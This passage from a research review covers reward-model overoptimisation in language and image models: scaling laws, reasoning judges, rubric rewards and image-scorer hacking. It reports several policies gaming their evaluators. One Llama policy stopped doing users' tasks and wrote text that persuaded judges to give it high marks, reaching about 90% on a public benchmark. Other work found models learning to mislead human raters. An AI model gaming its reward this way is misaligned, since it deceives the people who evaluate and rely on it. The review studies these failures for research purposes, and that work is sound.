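| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The best of 60,000 drafts is hardly better than the best of four, and by d = 4 the gain has disappeared. The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who picks from 1,000 drafts instead of 147 loses only 5%. The last row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions only up to n = 60,000.

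They attribute the shape to two kinds of error. A high proxy score is partly luck, so choosing the highest score partly selects for noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes the reference score rise more slowly but can't make it fall. They think it falls mostly because optimisation produces outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which suggests they scored unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

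A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be carried over to the other. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the reference score against the proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human labellers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n to be of similar quality when their average rewards were equal.

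More preference data raises the peak reference score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the score about a tenth less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. A plain logarithm, which would make the two gains equal, fitted nearly as well in several of their tests. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

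Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the reference and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs.

Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could. Less than four years later, a policy with 8 billion parameters learned to actively manipulate a proxy.

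### Judges that reason and judges that answer at once

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, tested whether a judge that reasons before giving a mark trains a better policy. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 examples that the reference judge had marked.

The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give only the mark. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its marks (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them more the closer their marks came to the reference judge's. This mainly taught them to finish their answers properly, and malformed answers fell from 5–10% to under 1%.

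Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They scored each policy on held-out prompts with both its training judge and the reference judge.

With non-reasoning judges, the results followed Gao and colleagues' pattern. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their reference scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge ended up severely hacked. A KL penalty didn't prevent this at any of the four weights tried.

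With reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Based on the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that persuaded judges to give it high marks. The judge already had instructions to look for manipulation and mark it as very poor work. Liu and colleagues rewrote these instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

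Policies trained against either kind of judge therefore learned to mislead it. The falling reference score in the non-reasoning runs looks worse, but it made the problem visible. A developer who watched only the reference score would have stopped those runs and released the Llama policy.

### A 90% win rate without doing the task

The same policy also scored well with a judge that was not used in its training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. For its 250 creative writing prompts, the judge was GPT-4.1 and the baseline was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%.

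The benchmark corrects these scores for style, so a preference for long or heavily formatted answers is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-4.1 also compared responses in pairs, whereas the judge used to train the policy scored them one at a time.

On the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths questions, the policy scored only 39.1%. The baseline was stronger there, and such questions may give a judge more to check. A story request gives the judge fewer facts to check, which would make it easier to win at creative writing without writing a good story.

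The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard. When policies were trained with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), their reference scores still fell as training went on, though less than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size. Reasoning judges don't always produce a policy that misleads stronger judges, but one such policy is enough to make a high rank on this benchmark poor evidence of good writing.

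### Distillation, rubrics and longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what made the difference. Before each training run, they used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the judge's marks agreed with the reference judge's on 738 examples. On the scale used here, 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score of its policies |
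|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 85.99 | In between |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | Low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.88 | Lower than with medium effort |

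The reference judge marked down the policies trained with the judge that agreed with it best. Two other judges were only 0.05 points apart but had opposite results.

On the fixed examples, rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90. They added less than two points for a judge trained on the reference judge's marks, and the resulting policies still hacked their judge.

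Longer reasoning helped raise the reference score. Low-effort judges wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict, medium-effort ones 200 and high-effort ones 982. Only high effort combined with distillation led to consistently high reference scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not just its verdicts, may be essential.

At least one of those high scores came from a policy that didn't do its task, so this conclusion needs care. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn its blind spots, so a policy that misleads the small judge can mislead the large one too. Or careful reasoning may block the crude tricks, so the policy finds ones that work on strong judges in general. GPT-4.1's verdicts support the second explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the distillation. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) also supports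 it, finding that in maths, judges from other model families often accepted wrong answers learned against one judge. Researchers could test the first explanation by distilling a judge from another model and checking whether gpt-oss-120b still gave the resulting policy high marks.

Comparing drafts instead of scoring them individually didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues trained pairwise judges to compare each draft with every other draft for the same prompt, and used each draft's share of wins as the policy's reward. This took about six times as long, so they tried it only with the Llama policy and judges of 8 billion parameters. The reasoning judge picked the draft the reference judge rated best 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning judge did so 90.0% of the time.

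The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again declined in reference score. The policy trained with the reasoning judge used the same kind of manipulation and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts.

### Why agreement on a fixed set predicts so little

Like the stories in *LitBench*, the 738 test examples existed before training began, so they would not have shown how a judge would mark the text the Llama policy wrote after 1,000 steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can be misleading for this reason.

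A reward model's accuracy partly predicts the quality of the policies it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy was a good guide to results in best-of-n sampling, while in reinforcement learning high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results. That fits the KL measurements, because best-of-n can only pick outputs that the starting model already writes.

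In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons judges give for their choices. They trained a Qwen3 8B policy once against each of two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Both judges awarded steadily higher rewards during training, but on outside tests one policy improved and the other collapsed. The judge behind the collapse more often chose the right reply for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, someone describes a presentation that went terribly, and a judge correctly prefers the kinder reply but gives the bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on that judge's choices could learn to write bullet points instead of kind replies.

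Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with how well the trained policies performed. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason was also sound. But they compared only a few judges, all with very similar accuracy, so this was a weak test of whether accuracy predicts performance. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided which judges' reasons matched them. Some of the outside tests also rely on LLM judges, which Liu and colleagues showed a policy can mislead.

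### What a stand-in reader can show about real ones

Nearly all studies of overoptimisation use a model as the reference judge, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Researchers usually make this judge much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

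A falling reference score is strong evidence that a proxy has failed to represent the source of its labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, that source never contradicted itself and was a neural network of the same general type as the proxy. Human readers often disagree, which makes them harder to represent, so if a proxy fails in this experiment, developers have little reason to trust one trained on human judgments. But the experiment doesn't show where the peak lies for human readers, so developers can't use it to choose a safe KL divergence or a safe value of n.

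A rising reference score is weaker evidence, because the reference judge may share the proxy's weaknesses. In maths, researchers can check a judge's verdicts against the right answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small policy on school maths problems with a judge that never saw the solutions. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 69% to 90%, while the policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at about 60%. Rewarding the same policy for correct answers raised its accuracy by about five points. Prose has no answer key, so someone has to read the outputs, as Liu and colleagues did. Reading the Llama policy's output is enough to see that it isn't a story.

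Human readers would also differ from gpt-oss-120b in less obvious cases. Lai and colleagues found that it agreed with human preference labels 76.5% of the time on one benchmark and 64.5% on another, though neither benchmark is specific to fiction. Liu and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of requests, and their only separate test of writing is the creative part of Arena-Hard. A policy that satisfied gpt-oss-120b without misleading it might still write stories that many people disliked.

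People are also poor reference judges in some ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that in question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. In prose, the equivalent might be an ending that feels profound until the reader thinks about it. An experiment with a synthetic reference judge can't show which of these tricks work on people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method, which measures how far a proxy departs from the labels but not how far the labels depart from what people want.

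## Written criteria as the reward, and criteria rebuilt from expert prose

Most judges in those experiments gave each output one overall mark. A rubric splits that mark into separate questions, such as whether a story's ending follows from its events. A developer can then see which answers earned the points and change the questions that reward the wrong thing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed using this kind of checklist as the reward in reinforcement learning, as a middle ground between a verifier's right-or-wrong verdict and preference rankings.

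### Two drafts and four criteria

In the simplest version, criterion k has a weight w_k, and the judge gives s_k = 1 if the draft meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward R is the total weight of the criteria that the draft meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria:

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

A rubric for the story about the bear and the seal might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
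|---|---|---|---|
| The bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The friendship grows out of something the two animals do together | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The ending follows from what happened at the beach | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The bear and the seal speak differently | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 8/10 = 0.8 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Draft A scores higher only because of the weights. If the friendship had a weight of 2 and the ending a weight of 3, both drafts would score 0.7.

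Yes-or-no answers also hide differences in quality. A barely believable friendship gets the same 3 points as a moving one, so once the policy meets that criterion every time, the rubric adds no reward for writing a better friendship.

A rubric can also list faults. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give faults negative weights, and a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Suppose the bear rubric had a fifth criterion, "uses stock similes", with a weight of −2, and only draft A used them. Draft B would gain 2 points and tie with A at 8 points out of 12.

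### Judges that preferred the replacement

Researchers at Meta tested whether LLM judges recognise expert prose, and introduced the work in a September 2026 blog post, "Towards RL for Superhuman Text: Unslopping AI". *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the technical report published that October, describes how they removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a good published computer science paper and asked a model to write a replacement of about the same length. They limited the length because models otherwise wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores.

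Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked only which section was better, the judge chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders, so a bias toward the first or second text can't explain this result.

Standard rubrics did worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for producing a rubric for each missing section, the model's section scored higher than the human author's every time. These rubrics tended to list the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model that had read the rest of the paper could include them all by summarizing the whole paper, while the human author lost points for leaving most of that material to other sections.

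These results assume that the published section is better than its replacement. That is plausible for carefully chosen papers, but Li and colleagues treat it as given, and some replacements may have been improvements.

### Revising the rubric until the experts win

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had used editors' corrections as labels. Meta's method, called Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), needs no new annotation, because it uses finished prose by experts. It revises the meta-prompt, the instructions that a language model follows when it writes a rubric for a particular passage:

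1. Remove a passage from an expert's text and have a model write a replacement from the same context.
2. Have a language model follow the meta-prompt to write a rubric for that passage. In the standard version it sees only the context, not the expert's passage.
3. Have a judge score both passages with the rubric, and subtract the model's score from the expert's to get the gap.
4. Show another language model, the optimiser, the meta-prompt, the gap and the examples where the rubric failed. Ask it for a revision that widens the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
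5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best version.

The meta-prompt has a maximum length, so the optimiser has to consolidate criteria instead of always adding more.

Li and colleagues first tried this on 52 sections, from eight papers for revising the meta-prompt and five for checking it. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and the replacement sections and also judged them, while Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the optimiser. On the five held-out papers, the average gap started at −4.2, turned positive in the fourth round and peaked at 2.76 in the fifth. Most of the change came from lower marks for the model, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' marks rose from 3.4 to 5.0. (Those final marks differ by only 2.3, so they probably come from a different round than the peak.)

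The revised rubrics rewarded a section for serving its own purpose, selecting its material, being concise and giving precise detail only where it belonged. The earlier rubrics had listed everything in the paper that a section could mention.

A method that widens the gap between human and machine text could also end up detecting who wrote the text. This is probably why *StoryAlign* ran into trouble when it trained a reward model on human stories against machine stories. Rubrics have the advantage that people can read them and remove any criterion that merely describes a machine's habits. Li and colleagues also checked the revised rubrics on human papers of different quality. The human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, 0.95 when it was middling and 0.37 when it was poor. A pure authorship detector would not be expected to separate good human papers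 from poor ones, so the rubrics probably measure some of the intended quality, though how much depends on how well the papers had been sorted.

The same rubric can give opposite results with different judges. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, still ranked Muse Spark's text above the experts' when using the revised rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles, while the three stronger judges ranked the experts' text higher.

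### Training on the revised rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B as a writer with GRPO, sampling 16 drafts per prompt. A much larger Qwen model scored the drafts with the revised rubrics. For papers, they trained on 2,244 sections, revised the rubrics again to expose the trained writer's remaining faults, and trained a second time. They kept a third set of rubrics for evaluation only. The scores below come from GPT-5.6, which was not used in training, and are scaled so that the human sections score 10.

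| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

After one round of training, the writer outscored the human sections on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Some of that fall was expected, since Li and colleagues designed the second set to catch this writer's faults. But the untrained model had scored higher on the same rubrics, so training had introduced new faults. A policy can therefore overfit even a rubric revised to favour experts.

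Every frontier model shown in the second column outscores the human sections, even though the rubrics were meant to make human sections win. Those rubrics had been fitted to one particular writer's weaknesses, which other writers didn't share.

Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score on the three sets, which puts the trained writer first with 9.6, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.4. Claude's lowest score comes from the first set, which was used to train the other model. The two models tie on the third set, which was used to train neither of them. A tie is still a good result for a 27-billion-parameter model, and the evidence supports it better than it supports first place.

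For stories, the model read a public-domain book up to the middle of a scene and had to continue in the same voice. The books used to revise the rubrics were by authors with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize. Li and colleagues favoured these authors' lesser-read works and discarded passages that a model could partly recite from memory. They ran only one round of training, which raised the writer model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 6.8 for the best frontier model, Claude Opus 5. The evaluation used the same story rubrics as the training and changed only the judge, and the first round on papers showed that such a score guarantees little. The books also set an old standard, because most public-domain prose is about a century old or more.

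Wikipedia sections improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge used in training, which they consider too weak for this task. The writer also received only the article's title and a section heading, so it may have lacked facts that better criteria can't supply.

### Long sentences that the rubric missed

Training on the story rubrics also changed the prose in ways the rubrics didn't penalise. Li and colleagues counted some simple features of the continuations, then tried multiplying the rubric reward by a second reward from a program that compares such features in the continuation and in the human author's passage.

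| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Rubric reward only | Rubric and program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

With the rubric alone, sentences became twice as long as the untrained model's and more than 1.5 times as long as the human authors'. A reader would notice that within a page, yet the writer's score was 8.2 with or without the program's correction. A program can reliably count words per sentence, and the LLM judge evidently gave no credit for getting sentence length right. Even with the program, questions and exclamations remained at less than a third of the human rate.

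### The 38 human judgements

On 29 September, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work on X with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that the human evidence consisted of 38 judgements. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained writer to the untrained Qwen model 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained writer 19 times.

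Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck. The researchers did prefer the trained writer to the model it started from, whose stories contained similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". But the researchers had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it rewards. None of the 38 judgements compared the trained writer with a frontier model or with the expert's original, so no human evidence supports its first place in the rankings.

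The October report is more careful than the announcement. Li and colleagues call the human comparisons small and preliminary, and acknowledge that the rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

### A misapplied criterion and a missing one

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed experiments to separate these failures. Their tasks were questions in medicine and science, not prose.

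To catch misapplied criteria, the researchers trained a small Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three frontier models, used only for evaluation, then checked the training judge's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three frontier models.

According to all three checkers, some of the points the policy newly earned were for things that weren't in its answers. With the weak judge, the share of such points rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

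Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the bear story, for example, it would give 4 points to a draft in which the bear befriends the seal but never goes home. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific point. A developer can prevent some mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria.

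The medical run with the strong judge shows the effect of an incomplete rubric. The three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The same models judged both times, so the rubric accounts for the reversal.

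When graded on a seven-point scale without the rubric, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to avoiding errors or to leaving something out. During training, the policy met more of the first kind of criterion and slightly fewer of the second. They note that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to test it.

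The bias towards completeness resembles that of Meta's first rubrics, which favoured a condensed version of the whole paper. It is much easier to list what a text should include than everything that could spoil it. Fiction probably suffers more from this bias than medical advice does, because much of a story's effect depends on what the author leaves unsaid.

A developer may not be able to check a story rubric by asking the same models to judge without it. In medicine, judges without a rubric noticed the padding, but in Meta's test, judges without a rubric usually preferred the machine's section to the expert's. For prose, only people can settle whether a judge's verdict is better with a rubric or without one.

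Rubrics may still improve on other learned rewards. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang et al. report that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced overoptimisation, and stress that the criteria must distinguish among responses that are already very good. This reduction is compatible with the Scale AI results, since the overoptimisation that remains can still be serious.

### Leaving out criteria at random

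A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step of training. Generic criteria make this worse because they recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy "well-organized" on any question by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, while always keeping at least three criteria.

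Removing one criterion from the bear rubric can change which draft wins. Without the friendship criterion, draft A scores 5 out of 7 and draft B scores 6, so B wins. If any other criterion is removed, A still wins. A's lead over B depends on its friendship scene, so removing criteria during training makes the reward for that lead less consistent. A draft that was better on every criterion would win whichever one was removed. GRPO compares the drafts in a group with one another, so they must all be scored on the same shortened rubric.

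Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, as the reference judge on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, the table shows the best reference score and the average over late training steps (400 to 600).

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
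|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changes the best score, so its main benefit is a slower decline after the peak. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it removed. Dropout would therefore mainly help developers who lack a good reference judge and might train well past the peak. In medicine, removing 60% of the rubric gave worse late results than keeping all of it. Each setting had only one run.

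Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 75% of the time, so the same trick still earns reward. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similarly worded criteria and removing each group together, which further improved the reference scores.

Dropout makes a rubric's criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add missing ones. Dropping other criteria won't discourage stock similes if the bear rubric has no criterion about them. These experiments also didn't test fiction, where a missing criterion may matter more than in a science answer.

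### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, ICML 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With the four bear criteria, the one about how the animals speak would be added after 300 steps with a weight of 1/2, and the other three would drop to 1/6 each.

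The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It compares the drafts in pairs, one criterion at a time, and a draft's score on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose the newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the other half. In a group of four, a draft that beat all three others on the newest criterion but only one of them on each older criterion would score 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.67. A single prompt with eight drafts and four criteria requires 112 comparisons.

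Motwani and colleagues argue that a model can judge its own stories because recognising a good story is easier than writing one. They had the model write several stories for a prompt and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often as the model had more stories to choose from. Outside academia, Moonshot AI used self-judged rubrics in 2025 to train Kimi K2, the model discussed in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025).

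Motwani and colleagues also trained the same model on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Its reward rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate on a fiction benchmark did not consistently improve. With the new method, the win rate kept improving beyond 1,000 training steps, and people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 70.5% of the time.

That is stronger human evidence than Rubric Dropout has, since it comes from people reading fiction. But the comparison is with an untrained model, so by itself it can't show that the gain came from adding criteria gradually. The method also replaced absolute scores with pairwise comparisons, and training on a fixed rubric helped somewhat too.

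Language model judges compared the two training methods more directly. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the new method beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, far more often than the fixed rubric did (57.5%). Each evaluation has GPT-5.2 judge only 40 pairs of stories, seven times each, so the 280 verdicts are less informative than verdicts on 280 different pairs would be. On a second writing benchmark, the new method scored 80.9, barely above the fixed rubric's 80.3, while the starting model scored 77.0.

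## Image generators trained on preference scores and public votes

People can compare two pictures in seconds, but two short stories take minutes to read, so researchers have collected far more choices between pictures. *LitBench* had 43,827 training pairs of stories. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairs of images. Even so, generators trained on preference scores have learned to oversaturate colours, add people nobody asked for and turn storybook illustrations into photographs.

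### Whose choices the early scorers learned

One popular early scorer did not use the prompt. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, built it to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" According to Schuhmann's *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), the scorer's second version learned from ratings of AI-generated images, logos and 250,000 photographs from the website DPChallenge. It computes a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the numbers that CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, produces for an image. More complex versions predicted the ratings slightly better, but the developers kept the simple one because they liked the look of the images it ranked highest.

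The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then trained its first version on about 600 million images with a predicted rating of at least 5, roughly a quarter of LAION's images with English captions. The raters' taste therefore shaped the generator before anyone trained it on preferences.

Three scorers from spring 2023 took the prompt into account. *Human Preference Score* (2023) fine-tuned CLIP, which turns the image and the prompt into vectors, on users' choices of one image from a set of two to four. The score (HPS) is 100 times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a smaller angle gives a higher score. An angle of 73 degrees gives about 29. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) repeated the method with 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs of images.

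For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling company, most of them with at least a college education. The annotators rated images for their match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked between four and nine images per prompt. These rankings produced 136,892 pairs of images for comparison. Two annotators agreed about 65% of the time, less often than OpenAI's labellers did on summaries. The scorer trained on these pairs agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with one another.

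PickScore was trained on the choices of people who wanted the pictures they were judging. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues advertised a web app on social media. Users typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast, and trained PickScore, a version of CLIP, on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The loss amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula plus an allowance for ties.

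On 500 held-out examples, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for people. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but the people were their friends and coworkers, who had to guess what the user had in mind. With only 500 examples, the 2.5-point lead could be chance. The researchers also noticed a bias that matters more for training. PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP did, sometimes one that fitted the prompt less well.

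Newer scorers use larger networks that process both images and text. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scorers on four test sets. ImageReward averaged 65.3%, PickScore 69.5%, the second version of Human Preference Score 70.1%, and the third version, released in 2025, 74.8%. Much of the third version's lead came from test pairs in its own dataset. On ImageReward's test set, it scored 67.0%, less than two points above ImageReward.

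### How a score changes a picture made from noise

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. PPO adjusts a language model using the probability the model gives to each text it writes. A diffusion model provides no such probability for a finished picture, so developers needed other methods.

The model can predict the finished picture at any step, so Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to score its predictions over a 40-step process. Every prediction scored badly up to step 15. Better pictures then began to score higher, and from step 30 onwards the scores generally distinguished good pictures from bad ones.

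Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) stops at a random step between 30 and 40 and scores the generator's guess at the finished image. Training only on the last step was unstable. Because the scorer is a neural network, the computer can work backwards through it to calculate how to change each of the generator's weights to raise the score. ReFL also mixes in the generator's original training task to slow overfitting.

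Working backwards through the scorer is efficient, but it also reveals exactly which changes the scorer overrates. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier researchers who suspected that this makes such methods easier to hack. The alternative is to treat the scorer as a black box and compare its scores for several finished pictures made from the same prompt, as GRPO does with drafts.

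Ban and colleagues used a method of this second kind called DiffusionNFT. At each noise level, the generator predicts a direction v that leads between noise and picture. Let v_old be the prediction of the generator that made the pictures, and v* the direction that fits one particular picture. With the settings in the paper, the loss for that picture is

r · ‖v − v*‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2v_old − v) − v*‖².

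The weight r runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the picture's advantage A, which is its reward minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation across the whole batch. For advantages between −5 and 5, r = ½ + A/10. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the prediction that this picture alone would favour:

v = v_old + (A/5)(v* − v_old).

A picture one standard deviation better than its group thus moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards itself, and one that much worse moves it the same distance away. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the method divides by the spread of the whole batch, so it does not magnify trivial differences within a group.

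### Bright colours, plain scenes and bent rackets

In a January 2026 paper, Hong and colleagues examined how different rewards affect the pictures a model generates. They trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that builds a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text, so the failures they found are not limited to diffusion models.

The rewards came from the second Human Preference Score (HPS), an object detector called Grounding DINO, and a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt (ORM). A further run combined HPS with the detector. Over about 3,000 training steps, each reward mostly improved the measures that resembled it and often worsened others. In the run with HPS alone, the measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

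The HPS reward produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, but objects and their positions became less accurate. The detector and ORM rewards produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, which were often duplicated or misshapen. Distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs and blended bodies appeared under every reward, and one picture showed a human body with a bear's head.

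Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the pictures still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects. A sum of two scores can discourage a fault only if at least one of them penalises it. To test this, Hong and colleagues compiled 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a visibly defective picture for the same prompt.

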